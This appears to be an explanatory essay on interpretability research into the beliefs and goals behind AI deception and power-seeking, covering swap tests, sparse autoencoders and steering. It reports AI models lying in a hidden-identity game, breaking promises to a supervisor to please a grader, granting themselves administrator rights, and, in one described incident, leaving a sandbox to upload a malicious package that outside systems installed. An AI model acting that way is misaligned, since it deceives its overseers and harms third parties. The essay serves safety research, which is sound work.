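The assistant that gives itself administrator rights while setting up an auditor's account may be choosing the plan it estimates is most likely to succeed. Administrator rights help with almost any task on a computer, so such an assistant would include them in its plans for audits, backups and repairs, even if nothing inside it represented wanting power. An editor could lower the value it places on success, but that would make it worse at its job. A better target would be a variable for whether a step is permitted, if the assistant had one.

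A different model might have learned in training to value control for its own sake, and it could then have a single variable to edit. Someone who saw only the commands could not tell which kind of model it was.

### How models track what a character believes

Some parts of the worked example of a lie seem to exist in large models. EXPECT, for instance, requires a model to track what someone else believes separately from what is true. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examined how Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B do this. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

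The task used short stories about two people in a restaurant. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and Carla fills another with coffee. The language model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that person didn't see what went into it.

Prakash and colleagues proposed a causal model in which the language models number the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance and store the matching numbers together. When asked the question, the models first work out that the answer is, say, "the second drink", then look back to find out which drink that was.

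This account predicts that copying an activation from one story into another can produce an answer that is wrong for both. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her container with tea, so the answer to a question about her is the first drink. Copying the activation at the end of that prompt into a run on the original story, where the right answer is "coffee", should change the answer to "tea" if the activation holds the word itself. If it holds "the first drink", the answer should change to "beer", the first drink in the original story. In Llama-3-70B, copying the activation at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly without any edit.

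The researchers also found that when the text includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model uses the link between the two characters to fetch information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows.

These results are strong evidence that a 70-billion-parameter model has variables for other people's beliefs, at least in simple stories, and that changing those variables changes its answers predictably. But few people would have listed "the second drink" as a variable in advance, since we would naturally say that Carla believes her container holds coffee. The variables behind a lie could be just as unexpected. The stories also state everything the model needs to know and give it no reason to mislead anyone. Tracking Carla's belief on request is quite different from predicting what a user will believe and exploiting that belief.

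### Separate beliefs about two agents

A model that deceives one person in a group would need to represent that person's state of mind separately from everyone else's. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers can keep such representations separate. They used two agents far simpler than people. Each is a small random machine with a few hidden states, and the symbols it produces depend on its own state and the other machine's symbols. They trained four-layer transformers, with a residual stream of only 120 dimensions, to predict eight-token sequences produced by these machines.

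An ideal predictor would track how likely each hidden state is. Suppose one machine's three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other's two states have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each number in the first list by each number in the second gives the probabilities of the six combinations: 0.30, 0.20, 0.18, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08. The joint belief is therefore a tensor product, like the filler-role pairs in McCoy and colleagues' formula. The predictor could store all six numbers, or store the two lists and multiply them when needed.

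Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the beliefs about the machines start out separable in this way, they stay separable however long the machines interact. Separate beliefs need fewer dimensions than a joint belief, and the gap grows quickly with more machines. In one experiment with five machines, the joint belief needs up to 59,048 dimensions and the separate beliefs need 40. The trained transformers closely followed the smaller requirement.

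The researchers could also edit each belief separately. They replaced a network's belief about one machine with a belief from another sequence and left its belief about the other machine unchanged. In their main experiment, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the one an ideal predictor would make after the same change. Partial edits led to intermediate predictions, so the belief behaved like a continuous quantity.

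Edits worked much less well in two setups that included another type of machine. In one of them, changing the belief about one machine left the prediction further from the target than making no edit, and the researchers don't know why. The directions that were best for reading a belief also sometimes had little effect when used for editing, so the researchers had to fit a separate set for that. A good lie detector therefore might not help someone find where to edit the model.

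The separation depended on the network receiving both machines' symbols. When the researchers hid one machine's symbols, the beliefs became entangled, and in one example an ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Deployed models receive a user's messages but little information about what the user does elsewhere, so their beliefs about people might be entangled too.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any two streams of symbols can be described as the output of two interacting machines, so the existence of such a description is not evidence that a network uses it. They haven't yet tested any pretrained language model, and they say the key next step is to find beliefs when nobody knows the right answer in advance.

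### Labelled deception features and their failure

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would be a natural way to look for a variable for deception itself in large models, if they have one, since some SAE features carry labels like "deception and manipulation". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested such features in a game of hidden identities. They gave each model a made-up transcript of the earlier rounds, in which it was secretly the leader of one team. The other players then asked which side it was on, and an honest answer would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, but the study ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, so it is less informative about how often they lie.

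Most of the deception features the researchers checked in a Gemma model stayed inactive during most of its lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions responded reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting its features. But when they adjusted more than 100 deception-related features, including turning them down as far as the controls allowed, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs.

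The contrast with bananas may arise because a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" responds to betrayal as a topic, for example in stories. A model can lie without representing lying as a topic, as the coding assistant did in the illustration. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against turning down a labelled feature as a way to prevent lies. It is weaker evidence against editing the beliefs and goals behind the lies, which DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't try. They call their findings preliminary.

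The researchers had more success with 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information. Taken together, the SAE activations separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused, even without labels. But among the labelled features they examined in a smaller Llama model, the most informative concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantities. The activations may have separated trading from not trading rather than deception from honesty.

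### When a false statement isn't a lie

Players of hidden-identity games expect one another to bluff, so the models in the game might have been following the rules as they understood them. Smith and colleagues found the same ambiguity in MASK, an honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure and described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues showed it MASK prompts and asked who most likely wrote them, it very often named AI safety or machine learning researchers. MASK would count the reply to the president as dishonest, even though Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

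Sometimes the model's belief changes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. If the prompt really changed what Gemini believed, its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

In another case, a user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help to create a bioweapon, and asked it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. In the notation of the worked example of a lie, ASSERT contradicts TRUTH here, but Gemma can hardly expect the user to believe an answer that it admits is wrong.

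A researcher who collected all these outputs as examples of deception would fit one causal model to several different mechanisms. That model might fit none of them well, even if each mechanism had a simple causal model of its own.

### Defining a disposition by what would change it

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by asking what would change a behaviour, without first deciding what to call it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do what it thinks is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs, usually in training. They define it as how strongly the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences causally affect its behaviour. This is close to a causal model with a variable for the grader's preference, a variable for the behaviour, and an arrow between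 them.

To change the first variable, the team trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents describing what the grader rewards. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test.

Early trials showed that one belief can't always be changed alone. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents which said that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law. The researchers therefore began to set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers behaviour f and the leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

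gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(leadership prefers f)

where R is how often the copy in question shows behaviour f, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit keeps the measure from flattening out when a behaviour is already very rare or very common.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

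| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Observing whether it kept its promises under one set of beliefs could not have revealed this dependence.

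A similar experiment could test for strategic deception. Researchers could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether their listener can check a claim, and see whether only one lies. A strong effect would show that something like EXPECT shapes the model's behaviour.

It would not show where the network stores EXPECT, or whether anyone could edit it while the model runs. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training and did not broadly check what else that training altered. They also acknowledge that the "grader" in their documents may not match the model's own concept of a grader.

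Their definition deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. In the worked lie, these would be two different settings of WANT, and an edit that fixed one might not change the other. They also mention an Anthropic finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour, which suggests there may be something to edit.

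### Which variable would have stopped Claude Mythos 5?

It was unclear which variable to choose in one of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 and analysed further that September. Claude Mythos 5 had been told that its exercise, an attack on a fictional company, had no internet access. Once online, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

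The natural variable to edit is whether the surroundings are real. Mythos 5 could evidently judge this. When Anthropic showed other instances of the model each piece of evidence by itself, they classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly classified only about 1% that way.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with added signs that the internet was real. When these signs were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at roughly 45%. An edit with the same effect would have looked successful in the chain of thought while barely changing what the model did.

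One unambiguous line, stating that the host was live on the public internet, did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route in every replay, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload it. Perhaps the belief affects the model's actions only when the model is close to certain. Alternatively, the belief that the model states and the one that guides its actions may be separate variables.

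Weak evidence from the model's activations suggests a mismatch. Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, to 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, and found signs of "this is real" in 44. Anthropic warns that these translations can contain fabrications. It also regrets its earlier strong claims about what Claude believed, because it had based them only on what Claude said.

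Permission is another candidate variable. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If an internal permission variable weakened in the same way, an editor would have to reset it at every step.

Anthropic examined two other models that had attacked real systems in similar exercises, and different changes affected them:

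| Model | What it said about its target | What made it more likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | An unambiguous statement that the host was real, or a very recent reminder of the scope |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, which made it back off in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
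| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

Changing the model's belief to "this is real" would have been pointless for Opus 4.7, which already described its target as real. For the internal research model, Anthropic found another remedy that didn't involve changing its beliefs, which was to let it end a broken exercise without penalty. With those instructions, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

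It isn't clear that Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. But it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise. The worked example of a lie uses a single TRUTH variable, which may not describe a model that reasons itself into a convenient belief.

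### A result that would settle the question

The most convincing experiment would start with a large model that misleads people without being told to, in tasks where it acts as well as talks. Researchers would write down a small causal model of its lies in advance, then locate the variables for its own beliefs, the beliefs it expects the listener to form, and its goal. They would then edit one variable at a time in unfamiliar tasks. Changing the model's own beliefs should produce sincere mistakes, changing what it expects the listener to believe should produce silence or more careful lies, and changing its goal should produce honesty. Its actions should change along with its words. Editing the expected belief or the goal should have little effect on a second model that lies only by reflex.

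Deception would have editable variables if those predictions held across unrelated tasks. If each task needed its own variables, deception would be more like the discovered attacks in chess, and no single edit could remove it. Power-seeking could be tested in the same way, by checking whether one edit stops a model from taking more access than it needs across audits, backups and repairs, but still lets it use administrator rights when a task requires them.

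## Whether a close fit shows how the model works

Suppose researchers found variables for a model's beliefs and goals, and edits to those variables worked in every case they tried. They would still need to know what the edits would do in other cases. That depends on whether their approximation describes the model's computation or only matches its results.

Two formulas can give the same results and still differ in what an editor could change. "(P and Q) or R" is true in the same situations as "(P or R) and (Q or R)", so if a network always gives the right answer, you can't tell from its answers which formula it computes. But only the first formula needs an internal value for "P and Q", so a network that used the second would have no such value to edit.

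### Swapping a carry between two sums

Causal abstraction compares the effects of interventions as well as answers. A mapping pairs variables in the algorithm with parts of the network's activations. Changing a variable must affect the algorithm's answer in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's answer.

Geiger, in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses two-digit addition as an example. The causal model adds the way children learn to at school:

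- CARRY is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.
- UNITS is the last digit of the sum of the units digits.
- TENS is the sum of the tens digits plus CARRY.

For 17 + 25, CARRY is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, CARRY is 0 and the answer is 77. To test whether a network has such a variable, a researcher runs the network on both sums, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds CARRY from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. The causal model predicts 32, because the tens digits add up to 3 without the carry. An answer of 42 would mean that the copied part had no effect, while 77 would mean that it held much more than the carry.

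This swap test is demanding because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums, so a network can't pass just by being good at addition. Researchers repeat it on many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the prediction. They call the result interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short:

swap accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) for which network(b, with the part from s) = algorithm(b, with CARRY from s)

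The choice of pairs affects the score. If both sums have a carry, the predicted answer stays the same, so a swap that does nothing will pass. If half the pairs were like that, a useless mapping would score about 50%.

### How DAS learns the directions

To find the part of an activation that holds the carry, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a few directions in activation space. The swap then replaces the activation's component along those directions and leaves the rest alone:

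new h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

Here h_b is the activation from the run that receives the swap, h_s is the activation from the run that supplies the new components, and the columns of R are the directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. For example, if there is a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), with h_b = (5, 0) and h_s = (0, 10), the components along it are 3 and 8. The difference is 5, so the swap adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_b and produces (8, 4).

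DAS starts from random directions, performs swaps, and compares the network's outputs with the causal model's predictions. It adjusts the directions by gradient descent until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure swap accuracy on pairs they didn't use for training.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied DAS to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. Copying the model's representation of "October" from one question into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number to add worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage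 points lower, while swapping the answer worked nearly 100% of the time. So the model seems to combine the two inputs at that MLP.

Feucht and colleagues then asked how the model adds six months to August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. Language models represent months in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so the model might have counted around the circle. But at the token where the sum takes place, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

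They tested this by copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, which should produce "February". Such swaps worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without any edit. Copying from a question about months into an ordinary sum never produced a month, and it produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time if we count answers that were exactly 100 too high.

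These rates are well below 95%, but they are arguably better evidence because the researchers had trained the directions on each kind of question separately. The circle does exist in the activations, but someone who edited it to change the sum would have targeted the wrong structure.

### When the mapping does the work

Passing the swap test is necessary, but as Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, it doesn't guarantee that a model implements the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how bad the problem can get. DAS uses linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping may be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction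 of any network under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

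For example, one way to add two numbers is to double the first, then add the gap between them, so 17 + 25 becomes 34 + 8 = 42. Suppose a network adds digit by digit and never doubles anything. Its activation still identifies the input, so a flexible enough mapping can work like a lookup table that assigns "double 34, gap 8" to "17 + 25". If a researcher swaps in the gap from 30 + 47, which is 17, the algorithm predicts 34 + 17 = 51. The mapping only has to look up an activation that makes the network output 51, so the test succeeds even though the doubling happens only in the mapping.

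The theorem guarantees only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models ever learn the task.

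With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size, even though these untrained models couldn't contain an algorithm for completing sentences. The algorithm also fitted the small trained models that fail the task, though less closely. The theorem's condition that the network must solve the task therefore does little in practice to prevent misleading fits.

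Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and approached 100% only at the end of training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that a linear mapping can also contribute to the accuracy. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must either restrict the mapping and risk missing variables that the network stores non-linearly, or allow any mapping and learn nothing.

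### Restricting the mapping

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem long before language models, arguing that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that implementation is always relative to a class of permitted mappings. They suggest looking at generalisation and prediction to decide which mappings to permit.

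An extra experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports that reply. A mapping trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set, as a lookup table with no entries for the new names would. But the same kind of mapping did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so a strict enough test needs inputs that differ in kind from the training data, rather than a random part of the same data.

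Allowing only linear mappings seems reasonable for now. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence non-linearly, with a vector's direction representing the symbol and its size representing the position. But as of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable that way.

### A carry that the model doesn't use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a linear mapping can pass the swap test with a variable that the network never uses.

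Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is normally 0, and later layers add it to the tens digit. The network computes the carry for its answer elsewhere. DAS could choose the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. The activation is (1, 0) for 17 + 25 and (−1, 0) for 30 + 47. Replacing the first activation's component along the diagonal with the second's subtracts 1 from both numbers, which turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Later layers then lower the tens digit by one, and the network answers 32 instead of 42. The reverse swap gives (0, 1) and the answer 87 instead of 77. The causal model predicts both of these changed answers.

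The swap combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with one that changes outputs, although the network never connects them. DAS is prone to this because its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear mapping exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart. They prove a similar result under stricter conditions for the rotations that DAS normally uses.

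Sutter and colleagues found a real example in how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. Earlier researchers had failed to find a carry in the model with ordinary DAS. Sutter and colleagues made the mapping slightly more flexible by letting it stretch and skew two dimensions, and the swaps began to work. They then deleted those two dimensions from the activations. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly needed them. Networks can compensate for missing parts, so the deletion doesn't completely prove that the model doesn't use this "carry". But the researchers could also use the same distinction between inputs to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no real carry would do.

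Feucht and colleagues report that the same model represents a sum by its position in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A model that adds this way might get the tens digit right without computing a carry, as the school method does, so there may be no carry to find.

### Does DISCOVER escape the objection?

DISCOVER, which fits a sum of filler-role products to activations, is less exposed to these problems than DAS. It is fitted only to reproduce the network's activations, without using the network's answers. In the two-number example, it would learn that a carry changes the first number. Its edit would turn (1, 0) into (−1, 0), but later layers would not use the changed number, so the edit would correctly fail and the answer would stay at 42.

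The formula is also linear in the filler-role products, and researchers choose the fillers and roles in advance. With thousands of roles it could still memorise a lot, but the test on unseen filler-role pairs checks for this. Non-linear mappings fitted random networks perfectly, whereas DISCOVER failed this test when the network had no systematic structure.

But DISCOVER avoids the objection partly by making a narrower claim. It describes how a network stores its input, whereas the variables in the worked model of a lie don't appear in the prompt. A researcher could guess their values and fit a formula to the guesses, or use DAS to search for directions along which changing the activations makes the model stop lying.

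DAS can also produce parasite features. Suppose one direction distinguishes prompts where the user can check the answer, and an unrelated direction makes any answer more truthful. A mapping that combined the two would pass swap tests for a variable labeled "the model expects to get caught". The researcher would conclude that the model lies when it expects to get away with it, even if that expectation had no influence on its lies.

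### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

Swap accuracy rarely reaches 100%, and a middling score is hard to interpret. An algorithm that scores 70% might be roughly right about every input, completely right about some, or misleading.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain a model using different algorithms for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The model kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no account of which two numbers it had added first was fully accurate, and the best account seemed to depend on the input.

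The method assigns each input to an algorithm that works for it. If none does, the input goes to a trivial algorithm that specifies no intermediate steps. Researchers set a minimum swap accuracy and see how many inputs the non-trivial algorithms can cover. On a second task, simplifying logical expressions, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs when the required accuracy was 100%. One combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%.

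When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the required score to 80%, every candidate account of what the network was computing covered all the inputs by itself. A score of 80% therefore couldn't distinguish between the accounts, which is a good reason to give such a score little weight elsewhere.

A combination of algorithms is useful to an editor only if the editor can tell which one applies to a new input. Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a method for this in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then look for groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

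They tried this on a network that had learned "(P and Q) or R". A location that seemed to hold the final answer had a swap accuracy of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups, and in the group that fitted well, "P and Q" was false. The answer in that case equals R, so the location held R and not the answer. Repeating the procedure revealed a separate value for "P and Q", so the network used "(P and Q) or R" and not the equivalent formula.

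The method also works on pretrained models. Gemma-2-2B answered questions about ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds a statement by its place in the list. This held for the first three statements and the last, but mostly failed for the six in between. The earlier study of how models track characters' beliefs by order of appearance used stories with only two characters, so it couldn't have revealed a failure in the middle of a list.

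High accuracy within a group can also be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Puyin and colleagues examined directions meant to encode the language spoken in a given city. Swap accuracy was 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so the 98% is weak evidence that the directions encode language. They failed on swaps between cities with different languages, which are the swaps an editor would care about.

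Puyin and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to propose the algorithm, and that they mostly tested single variables. With several interacting variables, errors could add up until no large group fits well.

### Checking a network against a specification

In all these studies, researchers had to guess the algorithm. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao started from a specification that theorists had already written, a short program that adds 1 to a binary number. It is written in a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. Unlike decompilation, their method tests whether a trained network follows a given program.

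For each output position, the program has three variables: the input bit, a carry that is 1 if all the bits to the right are 1, and the output bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1. For the input 1011, the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1, 1, so the output is 1100. In decimal, 11 becomes 12.

They trained a two-layer transformer with 403,840 parameters on examples of inputs and outputs, without showing it the program. They then used DAS to look for each variable at each stage of the network, allowing a single direction per variable. The program's structure also predicted where each variable should be, and all three predictions were correct. These are the swap accuracies for 16-bit numbers:

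| Variable | Where it was found | Trained network | Trained network, wrong rule for the output | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | Attention, layer 1 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Carry | MLP, layer 1 | 96% | 96% | 51% |
| Output bit | MLP, layer 2 | 97% | 52% | 50% |

For the wrong rule, Lu and colleagues made the output bit 1 only if both other variables were 1. Accuracy fell to chance for the output but didn't change for the other two variables, whose rules were the same as before. The untrained network also scored at chance. Untrained networks scored above chance in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, which used a far more flexible mapping than a single direction.

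Being able to read a variable from the activations isn't enough to show how the model works. Simple classifiers could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swaps along the classifiers' directions worked only 68% to 82% of the time.

This is probably the best current example of how to verify a proposed algorithm, because each variable could have failed by itself and the controls did fail. But the network is tiny, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether larger networks that do many tasks also keep each variable in one direction. There is also no theory that prescribes how a network should lie, so researchers would have to guess at a specification for deception.

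### What an average can hide

The inputs that matter most for safety may be the rarest. Suppose an approximation is perfect on 95% of inputs, and every swap that involves one of the other 5% fails. Each swap uses two inputs, so the swap accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Azarm and colleagues estimated power-seeking at no more than about 5% for any model, so an approximation could score 90% and still be wrong about every instance of power-seeking.

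Rarer behaviour is even easier to miss. If a model deceives people on one input in 1,000, an approximation that fails completely on those inputs would lose only 0.2 percentage points from its score. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would include none of them about 37% of the time.

Puyin and colleagues found that failures cluster in particular kinds of input, which makes them a bigger problem than if they were scattered at random. Deceptive cases could easily form such a cluster, since a model may work quite differently when it is misleading someone. An edit designed on ordinary inputs would then pass every routine check but fail on the deceptive inputs it was meant to correct.

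Researchers could also use the clustering to train a classifier that detects inputs outside an approximation's range. It could run alongside the edit and alert a person when the edit is unreliable. But training it requires examples where the approximation fails, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test may not produce any.

### Predicting the inputs that nobody fitted

Researchers could measure directly whether a close fit on ordinary inputs predicts success on rare ones. One team would train several large models to mislead users, each by a different rule. For example, one model might lie whenever a task has failed, and another only when a task has failed and the user can't check. If users can rarely check, the two models behave the same way on almost every ordinary input.

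A second team, which doesn't know the rules, would write down rival causal models, limit each variable in advance to a few linear directions, and fit them on ordinary inputs alone. Before seeing anything else, it would publish its predictions for swaps on the inputs where the rivals disagree, such as a failed task that the user can check. The same procedure should score at chance on an untrained model, and deleting the directions it finds should disrupt the lying.

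If the approximations with the highest swap accuracy on ordinary inputs also predicted the rare cases and identified the right rules, a close fit would be good evidence of how a model works, at least for lies that developers had trained into it. If those approximations did no better on the rare cases than ones with lower scores, swap accuracy would be informative only about inputs like those tested. Anyone who wanted to edit deception would then have to collect real examples of it first and test every edit on them.

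## Whether finer edits have fewer side effects than steering

An edit can work on every input researchers try and still change behaviour they didn't mean to change. The main practical argument for symbolic edits is that they avoid this by changing only one part of a representation, whereas steering pushes the activation in a direction that other behaviours may also depend on. The argument is plausible, but experiments so far have tested only parts of it.

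### How far a steering vector spills over

Suppose a researcher steers a model with a vector of strength 8 to make it flatter its users less. The steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Steering then also moves the activation by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 along the refusal direction. If activations for refusing and complying typically differ by 6 along that direction, the unintended shift is 40% of that difference.

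A cosine of 0.3 is unlikely to arise by chance. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which would produce a spill-over of only about 0.13. A spill-over of 2.4 would therefore suggest that the two behaviours share something in the network.

A researcher can remove the overlap by subtracting 0.3 times the refusal direction from the steering direction. The resulting edit has no component along the refusal direction and keeps 91% of the intended push (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). But the researcher has to know the refusal direction in advance and repeat the procedure for every other behaviour worth protecting. Later layers may also mix the directions, so the edit could still affect refusal.

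### When a swap of fillers spills over too

Constituent surgery can also have this problem. Say the subject role has the vector (1, 0) and the object role has (0.3, 0.95), so their cosine is about 0.3. An edit replaces the subject "cats" with "birds". If a later layer reads the object by multiplying the activation with the object's role vector, the edit changes the result by 0.3 times the difference between the vectors for "birds" and "cats". The object then looks slightly more like "birds" too.

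A network can avoid this by reading its roles with unbinding vectors, which Zhang and McCoy use. Each unbinding vector has a dot product of 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. For the object here, that vector is roughly (0, 1.05), which picks up nothing stored in the subject role. Overlapping roles are therefore harmless if they are linearly independent and later layers read them with unbinding vectors.

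When there are more roles than dimensions, the roles cannot all be read without interference from one another. Take the roles (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The only vector whose dot product is 1 with the first role and 0 with the second is (1, 0), and it picks up 0.6 of any change to the third. The 3,771 roles in the Python task would need at least 3,771 dimensions to be linearly independent. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be very accurate without full independence, so the interference may be small in practice.

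The edits succeeded about 90% of the time, and success required avoiding some side effects. For example, an edit that moves "polite" from the tourists to the economists must leave both nouns and the verb unchanged, or the answer will be wrong. But this doesn't test whether the edited model would still refuse a dangerous request.

### Removing one behaviour and measuring the others

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured spill-over between kinds of refusal. They wrote 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyrighted, sexually explicit, deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy. For each request, they compared the model's activations when it was told to comply with those when it was told to follow safety policies strictly. They used the two main directions of difference within each category as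 that category's subspace.

They then deleted one category's subspace from the activations and measured how the model's preference for "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" changed in all five. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so a change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55. These are averages over the last 12 layers of three models:

| Model | Effect on the edited category | Average effect on the others | Largest effect on another category | Effect of deleting random directions |
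|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

On average, the other categories moved 91% to 96% as far as the one the researchers meant to change. They found broadly similar patterns in three larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and in separate tests on jailbreaks and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), though the strength of the effects varied between model families.

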